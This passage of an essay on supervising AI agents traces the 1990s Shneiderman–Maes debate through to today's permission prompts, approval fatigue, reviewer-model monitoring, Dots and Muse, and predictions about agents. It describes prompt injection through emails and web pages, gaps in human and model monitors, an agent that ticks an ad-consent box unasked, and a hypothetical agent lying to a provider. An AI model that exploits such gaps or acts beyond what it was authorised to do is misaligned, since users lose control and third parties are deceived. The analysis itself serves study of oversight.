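While researchers were adding sliders to chat, many programmers adopted agents that run in a plain text terminal, the kind of interface that direct manipulation had replaced. De Masi cites a study of more than 129,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that estimated coding agent adoption at 15% to 23%. The leading agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, come from competing companies but work through a stream of text. Even Cursor, a graphical editor, runs its agent in a text panel.

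De Masi gives three reasons. First, language models read and write text, so they can operate a terminal without interpreting a picture of the screen. Second, the user can read the same stream, which lists in order the request, the agent's actions, the results and any requests for approval. Third, people no longer have to memorise commands. The first reason is likely to matter less over time, since De Masi's figures on how badly agents handle graphical screens come from a 2024 test and the models have improved a great deal.

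The second reason is only partly right. People don't always read a record that they could read, and a stream of text is transparent only to someone who can follow the code in it. Copilot's output was also text, but one of the near-novices in the map study said "I'm scared" when it gave them a file of 403 lines.

The popularity of terminals also isn't experimental evidence, and De Masi proposes an experiment in which people would oversee the same task through a text stream and through a graphical replay. But the success of terminals fits the results from DirectGPT. Programmers can refer to parts of their code by name, so they lose little by not being able to point. They can also inspect each proposed change line by line and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, which gives them much of what Shneiderman wanted from direct manipulation without icons. De Masi accepts that visual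 design and spatial work need more than text.

### Shneiderman's control panels

Shneiderman returned to the subject in March 2026 with a keynote at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for information. The keynote's theme, according to CHIIR's *Keynote Speakers* (2026), was "supertools" that amplify people's abilities, with compact control panels and ways to limit a search, such as choosing a time period in Google Scholar. He called generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed", according to *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction* (Shah and White, 2026).

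Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to his mailing list, described the proposal in more detail. Users would begin with a request in ordinary language. Beside it, a panel of buttons, menus and sliders would show the goals, styles, tones and formats they could choose, and further panels would help them refine the result. He said ChatGPT had 25 built-in styles that most users didn't know about and so never asked for. The AI could set the defaults and recommend options. He also thought this design would avoid giving the impression of a human-like agent and make it clearer that users are responsible for the results.

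Shneiderman has partly changed his position since 1997, when he distrusted software that inferred what people wanted. He now accepts that people can start a task in language and that AI can choose the initial settings, as long as people can see and change them. The settings panel would help with the gulf of envisioning, since users who see "audience" and "length" will think about both. He believed it would lead people to take on more ambitious tasks, but he reported no experiment.

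The closest evidence comes from Faraji and colleagues, who gave educators ready-made buttons for planning a course. The educators' workload was also lower with the buttons than with chat, at 2.25 against 3.30 on a seven-point scale. Experts had analysed that task beforehand, whereas ChatGPT's users might want anything, so a fixed panel would often show the wrong options. Shneiderman's answer is to customise the panels, but then users may not know where a control will be next time, which was his own complaint about adaptive menus.

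Before the conference, he had written to one of its two chairs, Chirag Shah of the University of Washington. He argued that people have goals and intentions, while a computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)", and that the word "agent" was the source of many misconceptions. Shah liked the word "supertool" and agreed that AI systems have no agency, but thought "just a tool" understated what was at stake. He replied that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn and make it unclear who deserves the credit, because people deploy these systems as if they had agency.

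Shneiderman and Shah meant different things by "tool". Shneiderman used the word to put the user in charge, while Shah accepted it because an exceptionally powerful tool can affect its users in ways that a hammer can't. Shah's position is closer to Lanier's, but he doesn't claim that agents don't exist. Shah also proposed a competition to design a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window.

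The other chair, Ryen White of Microsoft, has argued for agents. In a 2024 article that Shneiderman quoted and recommended, White called natural language an expressive and powerful way to tell a search system what one wants. He argued that agents would save people from breaking a large task into smaller ones, because the system could divide it up and give each part to a specialised agent.

Cartokit's menus also relieved people of much of that work, but they left each choice to the user. White's agents would do the work and make many of the choices too. That helps someone who only wants the answer, but someone who would have learned from the options loses that chance. A person with a sore knee who asks an agent to find a good surgeon may get an excellent list. If they had used a panel that offered "surgery", "physiotherapy" and "wait and see", they would have seen that they had a decision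 to make, though a good agent could also have asked about the alternatives.

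## How people supervise language-model agents

People who work by direct manipulation automatically supervise the job because they see each step as they take it. If they hand the job to an agent and leave, they see none of the steps and can control the work only through features that a designer added. Maes's mail agent had a few such features, including thresholds and a report, but most of its mistakes affected only one message. A language-model agent may work for minutes or days, and each step depends on earlier ones, so a mistake can affect the steps that follow.

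### Ways to control a long task

Suppose a user gives an agent three days to find a cheaper internet contract. The agent will compare providers, ask the current one for a discount and, if that fails, arrange a switch. The user could supervise it in several ways:

| Method | In this example | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The user reads the three steps and agrees to them | Prediction of the main steps, but not of the choices within them |
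| Permission prompts | The agent stops before it sends a message to the provider | Control over one action, if the user reads the prompt |
| Spending and access limits | The agent can't agree to more than $50 a month or open the user's work email | Control in advance, and prediction of the worst outcome |
| Live view | The user watches the agent fill in a form | A chance to notice a mistake |
| Interruption | The user stops the agent and finishes the form by hand | Control, if the user notices in time |
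| Undo | The user cancels the new contract within the first two weeks | Control afterwards, but only over reversible actions |
| Activity log | The user reads what the agent told the provider | A record |

Limits are the only method here that works while the user is asleep and has nothing to approve. A user who doesn't know which provider the agent will choose still knows that the bill can't exceed $50, much as Kasbah's sellers knew their minimum price. But limits only work on things that software can check. A spending limit wouldn't stop the agent from falsely telling the current provider that the user is about to move abroad.

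Most products combine several methods. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent called Work that shows a to-do list and its progress, and asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. ChatGPT agent, a 2025 OpenAI product, let users switch between a list of its actions and a view of its desktop, and take over at any time. It could also ask for feedback, but the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that in some cases it went ahead if the user gave none. Asking in this way gives little control to a user who is away.

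OpenAI advised users of that product to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page. A vague request makes it harder to tell whether an action is part of the job. The advice is sensible, but it discourages requests much like those Negroponte wanted to give his digital butler.

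### What Dots and Muse do without asking

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026, are close to the agents Maes described. They learn about their users, start work unprompted and keep working while the user is away. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

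OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a dot does before anyone asks. It may notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or work with the user to rearrange volunteers' shifts when two clash. It may spot that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and look up the shop's price-match policy, but it starts the refund request only after the user approves.

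Buying things requires more from the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, and the agent never gets the card details. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. Steele adds that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time.

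Meta's Muse can make suggestions unprompted, such as a menu for a dinner party, and turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Once it has a goal, it can fill in forms and negotiate for the user. *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. Users choose which apps Muse can reach, and whether it may only read their mail or also send it. They can also see a full record of what Muse has done and what it plans to do. The plans are more useful than the record of past actions because users can still change them.

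A second agent, Sentinel, checks everything that Meta's personal agent, Muse, tries to send to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Sentinel can allow the action, block it or ask the user. Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without further approval. A permission can cover a single transaction, or everything of one kind for a week. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex.

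Both companies mainly have their agents ask the user before spending money or sending messages. That follows from Horvitz's reasoning, but it leaves the agent's earlier choices unsupervised. A user who approves a $40 internet contract sees the price and the provider, but may not learn that the agent ruled out a $30 one because of bad reviews. This evidence also comes from the companies' own accounts of how their products should behave, not from tests of the products.

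### How carefully people read permission prompts

The best evidence on permission prompts comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which in manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

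A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests from a competent agent deserve approval. An experiment in the same article is more worrying. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through an outside company and gave them coding tasks. Halfway through, one prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

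Anthropic then tested auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, including 800 that people had let through, but missed six that people had caught.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its security systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not clearly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

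Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, but only 3% of individual requests. This is probably because a plan describes the job in terms the user cares about, while a prompt often concerns a single command whose purpose is hard to see. In Norman's terms, the plan has less semantic distance. Users also have far fewer plans to read.

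Permission settings in Claude Code are relevant to Maes's claim that trust would grow as people used an agent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Of those users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

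People do delegate more, as Maes expected, but she expected them to do so because the agent had proved reliable. The figures don't show how many users wrote their rules for that reason and how many were tired of clicking. The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, since a dangerous command is just as dangerous after fifty harmless requests.

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On this evidence, the change makes users safer. But it doesn't give them back control in Shneiderman's sense, because they now have to trust one model's judgement of another. The reviewing model is also better suited to catching commands nobody would want than to catching reasonable choices the user would have made differently.

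### People watching agents work

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* tested two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on 31 people. Most of them used chatbots often, but all were new to agents. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, out of a set of three: planning a three-day holiday with flights and somewhere to stay, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Both agents let users see the computer they were working on and take it over. People generally finished the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and the agents impressed them. But the researchers identified five barriers:

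- The agents' abilities did not match what people expected of them.
- The agents presumed that people trusted them, without having shown that they deserved it.
- They did not adapt to the different ways in which people like to work with others.
- They produced an overwhelming amount of communication.
- They lacked the "metacognitive" abilities, meaning awareness of one's own thinking, that productive collaboration requires.

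The second barrier is the opposite of the gradual introduction Maes and Kozierok recommended, because Operator and Manus started work on a stranger's holiday straight away. The fourth barrier shows that a live view and a detailed log can give users too much information as well as too little. Better models have probably reduced the first barrier since the study. It had no group who did the tasks by hand, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without an agent.

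Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto studied what people do while an agent works. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises their October 2026 study. They first interviewed 12 people. Ten said they watched agents to catch errors, but 11 drifted to other work, and seven of those ended up on their phones or on social media. One daily user admitted not knowing what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

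The researchers then built Sidecar, which shows "decision cards" for choices that the user's request left open. If someone asks an agent to organise a potluck dinner, for example, the agent has to decide how many dishes the guests should bring. A card shows that it has chosen a formula based on the number of guests, and the user can open the card to see the code. Sixteen people tried it:

| | Without the cards | With the cards |
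|---|---|---|
| Share of the waiting time spent away from the agent's tab | 35% | 13% |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (median rating) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (median rating) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

People paid more attention and found the work more demanding. One person's first reaction to the more prominent prompts was "don't tell me what to do". The waits lasted just over a minute, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks that take an afternoon. Five participants mentioned the novelty of the cards, which would wear off.

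A University of Washington study, summarised by Pipeline Mag, measured deference more directly. Its 48 participants, all novice analysts, reviewed the results of an agent's data analysis. On their own, they rarely thought of other ways to do the analysis. When the researchers displayed alternative analyses next to the agent's, people deferred less to an extreme result, by 0.63 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They also took about 138 seconds longer and reported more mental effort. Showing nine alternatives had no clear advantage over showing three.

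A little over two minutes is not long to spend on one important result, but someone who gets twenty results a day from agents would spend about 46 minutes. Experts also supplied the alternatives in this study, and an agent that had missed the best approach might leave it out of its list too. Neither study compared its design with an agent that asks about unclear points before it starts, which might take less of the user's time.

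### Experts who thought they had decided

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 people who analyse cause and effect for a living. Each used Claude Code to study a dataset and then recommended whether to extend or drop a policy.

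The analysis involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree. For each one, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were much more likely to abandon it when the agent favoured the other option.

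A further coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favoured. This had no clear effect on what people recommended, so they weren't simply copying the agent's conclusion. But the earlier decisions had largely determined their recommendations. Knowing only which options the agent had favoured in those decisions, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common one.

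Afterwards, more than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked for their reasons, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so the participants weren't wrong to follow the agent, and a persuasive colleague might have influenced them just as much. But one model can influence thousands of analysts in the same direction, while a colleague advises only a few. The participants could also have overruled the agent, since they had access to the data, enough knowledge to use it and the final say.

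These analysts probably met Maes's condition that users never feel out of control, even though a series of coin flips had decided much of their work. Shneiderman's conditions, that users can predict what the software will do and reverse what it has done, are harder to meet by accident, and a live view meets neither. It shows the agent's current step, which is little help in predicting what the agent will do in ten minutes, and the stop button next to it helps only someone who is still watching and can recognise a mistake.

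People therefore get more control from deciding a few important things than from watching everything. Limits let them make these decisions before the work starts, a good plan at the beginning, and decision cards while they can still change the result. Unlike a slider, none of these lets the user foresee each action, but they can make the outcome predictable within bounds the user chose.

### How much to delegate

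Some researchers think there should be a fixed upper limit. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide systems into five levels according to what the model controls:

| What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|
| Produces output that doesn't affect what the program does next | Everything |
| Chooses between paths through the program | How each function works |
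| Chooses a tool and what to give it | Which functions the program carries out |
| Decides which steps to take and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and her co-authors, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that risks to people grow with each level of control they give up. Errors accumulate over many steps. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make it reveal confidential information, then use that information to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find new victims. Trusting an unsafe system too much makes all of these risks worse. Mitchell and her co-authors accept that more autonomous agents can also be more helpful, but they prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

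The paper's top level covers only agents whose new code goes "beyond predefined constraints", so coding agents don't necessarily belong there, even though they now write and run new code all day. This makes the constraints more important than the code. An agent that writes programs on a sealed computer can do less harm than one with only two fixed tools, one for reading email and one for sending money, although the second ranks lower in the table. The argument is therefore strongest as a case for restricting what agents can access. It is weaker as a case for keeping a person involved, because Anthropic's testers were involved and still approved the dangerous command six times out of seven.

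In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) don't oppose automation, but they think too much research aims to replace human work and too little to improve it. They want "white box" agents that reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they go, so that people can step in at any stage. To show why this matters, they imagine coding agents that produce finished programs nobody can read, instead of source code. Programmers could then accept or reject the result but not work on it. Unger and Narayanan believe other professions are in roughly that position today, partly because software developers have published records of how they work and lawyers and doctors mostly haven't.

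They also want faster agents. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, they point out, you would at best be delegating to him, not having a conversation. This fits the DeepMind interviews, in which people wandered off while they waited. An agent that answered within a second or two would restore some of the quick feedback that Shneiderman valued. But somebody still has to look inside a white box, and the Washington study suggests that this takes time.

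The best case for wide delegation is that people no longer have time to review every step of an agent's work. Coding agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone who reviews every step loses much of the benefit and may be approving steps by reflex by the end. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Over the same period, the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

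Supporters of delegation can also point out that people already judge much of the work they pay for by its results. A company that hires a contractor to build a website tests the site rather than watching the contractor write the code. If software can also test an agent's results, and can catch dangerous commands more reliably than a tired person, requiring human approval at every step may only give a false sense of security.

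A principle from 1980s research on industrial safety is that automation changes people's work instead of just reducing it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, applies this principle to a study of work at Anthropic, where employees now monitor their agents and build tools to see what they are doing, which the study calls "meta-work". The study reports that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working. Anthropic sells agents, and more code does not necessarily create more value, but Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

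Some researchers hope to apply lessons from managing remote staff to supervising agents. In *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose treating agents as remote colleagues, with written "task contracts" that software can read. They admit that agents, unlike colleagues, have no social accountability and fail in unfamiliar ways, such as by inventing references.

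The contractor comparison works best when the result is easy to test and mistakes are easy to reverse, as with much software. It works less well for the judgement calls in Anthropic's trial, where no test could show which option was right. Many everyday jobs involve both kinds of decision. The user with the new internet contract can check the price in seconds but would have to read the log to find out whether the agent lied to get it.

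## How the predictions of the 1990s turned out

In January 1997, Maes predicted that the web browser would become the "one and only interface" within a year. She was wrong. A year later, most office workers still spent their days in word processors and spreadsheets installed on their own machines. Most other forecasts in the debate had no date, so they are hard to prove wrong. Several came true only after 25 years or under different names.

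The wording in the table below comes from Shneiderman and Maes's published debate and from Lanier's essay. Lanier is also the source for Negroponte's word "unequivocal".

| Who | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman | Screens should show "4,000 or more items" in an orderly way | Online maps and analysts' charts do, but a phone's home screen shows a couple of dozen icons | Right for specialists, wrong for most screens |
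| Shneiderman | "I do not believe that speech will be a generally usable tool" | Siri (2011) and Alexa (2014) brought speech into cars and kitchens, but people still type most of their work | Mostly right |
| Shneiderman | Natural language "has not been a success" | ChatGPT came out in 2022, and more than a billion people now use chatbots | Right for 25 years, then wrong |
| Shneiderman | The "anthropomorphic or social interface is not to be the future of computing" | Microsoft removed its cartoon assistant in 2007, but chatbots talk like people | Right about cartoons, wrong about conversation |
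| Shneiderman | Agents may mature by working "below the table" | Spam filters adapt out of sight, but feeds adapt in full view | Half right |
| Maes | "we will have to, to some extent, delegate certain tasks" | Software has filtered and recommended since the 1990s and has run whole errands since about 2025 | Right under other names, then right much later |
| Maes | Agents are "a complementary technique to well-designed interfaces" | Current agents come with approval screens, activity logs and ways to take over | Right |
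| Maes | The most successful agents are "pretty much invisible" | Recommender systems fit this, but chatbots and personal agents do not | Right until about 2022 |
| Maes | An agent "interacts with the application just like you interact with the application" | Anthropic (2024) and OpenAI (2025) released agents that look at the screen, click and type | Right much later |
| Negroponte | Agents are the "unequivocal" future of computing | Agents are common in 2026, alongside touchscreens and mice | Right much later, but overstated |
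| Lanier | "advertising will transform into the art of controlling agents" | Companies compete to influence search engines and feeds, and manipulative pages can mislead shopping agents | Right under another name, and increasingly right as worded |
| Lanier | Agents "would become the new information bottleneck" | A few companies' systems choose much of what people see | Right about the gatekeepers, unproven about the narrowing |
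| Lanier | An agent's "cartoon model" of its user will reinforce itself | Feeds learn from clicks on items they selected | Right about the mechanism, disputed about the effect |

### Twenty-five more years of pointing

According to the CHI 97 press release, supporters of direct manipulation argued that it had solved hard problems for two decades and was still in its infancy, so improvements to existing techniques should serve well into the future. This prediction proved correct. From 2007, touchscreen phones let people drag, pinch and tap with their fingers, and billions of people who had never used a mouse learned to do so.

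Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, predicted in 1993 that computers would stop waiting for exact commands and start inferring what people wanted, and that this style of interface would reach "everybody" in a generation of computers beginning in 1996. In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, Nielsen (2026) admits that the web and the touchscreen arrived instead, bringing "27 more years of pointing at things".

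Shneiderman was less successful in predicting what screens would show. Spotfire and its competitors gave analysts the crowded displays he wanted, and online maps give them to the public. But phones made the typical screen smaller, and the most popular apps show only a few posts or videos at a time. Users swipe through these by direct manipulation, and an algorithm decides what comes next. The apps leave out the overview, which Shneiderman had called the most important part.

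He had also hoped people would program computers by direct manipulation. In his 1997 paper, he praised systems in which users wrote a rule by showing the screen before and after a change. Nielsen had made a similar prediction and now gives himself half credit. Far more people can create programs now than in 1997, but they mostly do it by describing what they want in English.

Shneiderman's forecast has held up best on speech, partly because he named the exceptions. He expected speech to help disabled users, people whose hands or eyes were busy and people on the move. People have mainly used voice assistants in those situations, such as when setting a timer while cooking or choosing music while driving. The exceptions turned out to cover many people, since nearly everyone with a phone is sometimes on the move. Maes made much the same prediction in the debate, though she added that she had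 avoided speech in her own research because the systems often didn't understand her accent. Speech recognition has improved enormously since then, yet people came to use AI mainly through what Nielsen calls "an empty text field".

Shneiderman only described the past when he pointed out that natural-language products such as Q&A had disappeared from the market while direct manipulation had survived. But he drew lessons for the future from this, and they held up for 25 years. Even people who wanted computers to use language agreed with him about the technology. In 1996, Nielsen and his colleague Don Gentner proposed an interface built around language, but wrote that a computer capable of normal conversation would remain science fiction "for some time yet". Nielsen later judged that they had been right for 26 years and then suddenly wrong.

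### What became of Firefly

In 1998, Henry Lieberman and three other researchers held a panel on the future of agents at the conference that had hosted the first debate. *IUI and agents for the new millennium* (Lieberman, Bradshaw and colleagues, 1998) reported that intelligent interfaces were starting to appear in products and that opposition to them was softening. Microsoft bought Firefly that April, mainly to get its technology for storing user profiles, and closed Firefly's website the following year.

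Collaborative filtering, the idea behind it, did much better than the company. By the late 1990s Amazon was recommending products based on what other customers had bought, and Netflix estimated in 2015 that its recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people watched. Shneiderman had told the January audience that collaborative filtering would become important in many domains, so he and Maes were both right about this technology.

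Other agents from Maes's laboratory have similar descendants. Yenta searched its user's email and files for rare interests, exchanged information with other people's Yentas and introduced users who shared an interest. Social networks now suggest people to meet, though usually by examining their contacts. Sellers on Kasbah set a minimum price and let a program bargain for them, and eBay's automatic bidding similarly lets buyers set a maximum price.

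Spam filters are a clear example of a successful invisible agent. In 1998, Horvitz and three colleagues described a filter that learned to recognise junk mail from examples, and filters that learn became standard over the next decade. They sort incoming mail without requiring the user's approval for each message. Hardly anyone thinks of them as agents, and most people notice them only when an important message goes missing.

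This history supports Maes's claim that people would have to delegate, but her wording made the claim easy to satisfy. She said people would delegate "to some extent", to agents that could act for them "or that can at least make suggestions", so a list of recommended books would count. If she meant agents that could take over a person's errands, her prediction did not come true until OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse.

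Shneiderman hoped that adaptation would stay out of users' sight, as it largely has in spam filters but not in personalized feeds. Nielsen reviewed his own prediction that variety would replace consistency and found it only partly right. A feed's contents are unpredictable and differ for each person, but the buttons around it hardly change, and AI products have all settled on the same text box.

Even the interface itself may become less stable. Neely (2026), in *When the agent draws the screen*, describes A2UI, a Google project that lets an agent compose a form or a set of options for each task. The agent sends only a description, and the application builds the screen from trusted components. Neely, a consultant, expects such screens to succeed for one-off tasks but thinks people should keep a fixed interface for work they do all day, because they are faster with a screen they have learned.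 His view of all-day work closely matches Shneiderman's.

### Agents that use other people's software

Maes described an agent as someone who looks over the user's shoulder, notices their habits, and then offers to operate the application for them. Her own agents could do this only in programs that researchers had connected them to. Her description is now literally true, because current agents can take a picture of almost any screen and decide where to click.

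This may not stay true, since software can also include commands made for agents. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) tested how much an application's interface matters to an agent. They gave two small language models 255 tasks in six desktop programs, including Blender and the mapping program QGIS, and repeated the tasks with four releases of each program. The models used the programs' code libraries rather than the mouse. In all six programs, both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest. In QGIS, one model's success rate rose from 33% to 65%.

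One task was to colour a map of countries by GDP in equal steps. In the old release, the model had to build eleven categories by hand through a long series of poorly documented calls, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single operation that takes the width of a step, and the model finished in 11 turns.

The researchers then built commands specifically for agents. On a larger set of 368 tasks, these raised one model's success rate from 68.5% to 72.3%, and adding commands for whole goals raised it to 74.5%. These gains were modest, but the first set of commands also cut the text the models had to process by about 73%.

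Maes said that an agent is no substitute for a good interface, because users would still want to do some things themselves. These results add a reason she did not give, which is that the agent needs a good interface too. They don't show whether agents work better with commands than with a screen, because none of the agents used the screen. But if special commands prove cheaper to run and more reliable, agents may not operate software "just like you" for long.

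### Advertisers and agents

Lanier's forecast about advertising, one of the practical objections he put aside in his essay, has proved more accurate than most in the table. He imagined an arms race between "armor-plated agents" and advertising agencies full of hackers. Search engines have been in such a race since the late 1990s, as companies design pages to rank higher and search engines change their rules in response.

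That counts as a fulfilled prediction only if a search engine is an agent. By Lanier's definition, it is one only for people who have stopped trying to understand or adjust what it does. Agents that shop and fill in forms are a clearer test, because the people who write web pages now have to influence a program's choices.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 types of "dark patterns", page designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include boxes ticked in advance and costs that appear late. Two of the agents were commercial products, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. The other four combined a general language model with software for controlling a browser. The researchers told these four that they could abandon a task, since people often escape a manipulative page by leaving.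 For all six, they recorded whether the agent's written reasoning mentioned the manipulation and whether its actions avoided it.

The agents often failed to notice the manipulation, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. In one case, a GPT-4o agent was told to subscribe to a content creator. It mistook a box agreeing to personalised advertising for a required step and ticked it without asking the user.

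The researchers then compared the best agent with people doing the same tasks alone and with people supervising the agent. People working alone fell for the designs through habit and mental shortcuts, while the agent missed things because of how it worked through the page. Supervision helped, but it was tiring, and supervisors focused so narrowly on some parts of the agent's work that they missed others.

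The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But the study used designs that companies aim at people, whereas Lanier predicted that advertisers would target the agents themselves. A page written to exploit a particular model could do more damage. An agent that reads a page's code may also follow text that no person would see, even if it ignores a bright button that would tempt a person. The study confirms that pages can manipulate agents, but it doesn't settle who will win the arms race Lanier predicted.

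His other two forecasts concern how agents select what to show people. He thought agents would create a bottleneck because computer programs have more in common with each other than people do. That reasoning was wrong about feeds, where one program can show a million people a million different selections. It applies better to chatbots, where many people ask the same few models similar questions.

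He called an agent's crude picture of its user the "cartoon model", and joked that an agent would tell someone interested in Balinese ritual about a travel game show. Modern recommender systems have far more detailed information than a list of interests, but they still learn partly from users' choices among items the systems selected, so the loop he described is real. Eli Pariser popularised the same fear in 2011 as the "filter bubble". Researchers have disagreed since then about how much feeds narrow what people see, partly because people also narrow it for themselves.

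In their 1996 paper, Nielsen and Gentner had promised that "information comes to you". Nielsen writes that it did, but through social media feeds whose algorithms served the companies' goals rather than the user's, a problem Lanier had only hinted at. He and Gentner had wanted a butler, he says, and got "a carnival barker". This weakens Negroponte's forecast more than the long delay does, because the first software to bring people information on a huge scale did not work for them alone.

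### How to grade a vague forecast

Lanier also predicted that agents would deliver "an overdose of kitsch". Many people would say that AI-generated pictures have proved him right, but "overdose" is too vague to measure. Shneiderman's "generally usable" is nearly as vague.

Nielsen's review of his own forecasts shows how much a score depends on the scoring rules. He marked 12 predictions from his 1993 paper and 11 from his 1996 paper out of 100, and both sets averaged 71%. The prediction that people would describe what they wanted instead of pointing at it received 95. He gave only 25 to the prediction that users would be experts who had spent years learning to communicate with computers, because the interface that became dominant needed almost no training.

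He admits that grading his own predictions is a conflict of interest, and he published every mark so that readers could change them. Some marks are generous. He gave himself 60 for predicting that people and computers would stop taking turns, even though he calls the chat window the most rigidly turn-based design since the teletype. A dispute about one prediction has little effect on the overall result, since changing that mark to zero would lower the 1993 average only to about 66%.

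Nielsen's rule about time matters much more: he deducted nothing for lateness, because nearly all the predictions were late. Anyone grading them in 2007 would have failed many that now score highly. The same is true of Maes's and Negroponte's predictions. Shneiderman would have been the better guide for a company choosing a design in 1997, though a student choosing a subject for a forty-year career might have done better to follow Maes.

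Nielsen's forecast was also right for the wrong reasons. He assumed that computers would need neatly labelled information before they could act intelligently, and neither of his papers contains the phrase "machine learning". Maes came closer, since she preferred machine learning to hand-built knowledge, but her mail agent learned from one person's habits. Language models learned from text by millions of strangers, which makes them more like Firefly than like that agent.

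### Where Maes and Shneiderman stand now

Maes is still enthusiastic about personal automation, but she now directs much of her criticism at the people building it. In January 2025 she told Rogers that "extremely naive" engineers were optimising agents from a technical point of view and neglecting the people who would use them. She also predicted that their recklessness could bring on another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. Nearly two years later that has not happened, and the industry has grown much larger. Her prediction is as hard to prove wrong as the predictions of the 1990s, because she said only that a winter *could* happen.

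Maes also worries about what people lose by relying on AI. In Sullivan's *Rather than simply making machines smarter*, she says she has argued for decades against building the smartest possible machines to replace people, and worries that people will need one another less. Her own work still includes agents that act unprompted. In the 1990s, her group's Remembrance Agent brought up earlier messages from whoever had just written to the user. Memoro, a later device similar in spirit, is worn around the ear and records conversations, with permission, for older people with poor memories. It can answer a question about what the doctor said, or remind its wearer that a sister is visiting today. Ten residents of a housing complex tried it for two weeks and found it useful, according to Maes.

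Shneiderman has changed his position less. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) looked back on the debates and allowed that both views had value, but called it dangerous to start from machine autonomy. By March 2026 he accepted typed requests as long as they came with control panels. Responsibility is still his main concern. In his message to his mailing list that month, he singled out the recent study's finding that flattering chatbots made people less willing to accept responsibility for their actions.

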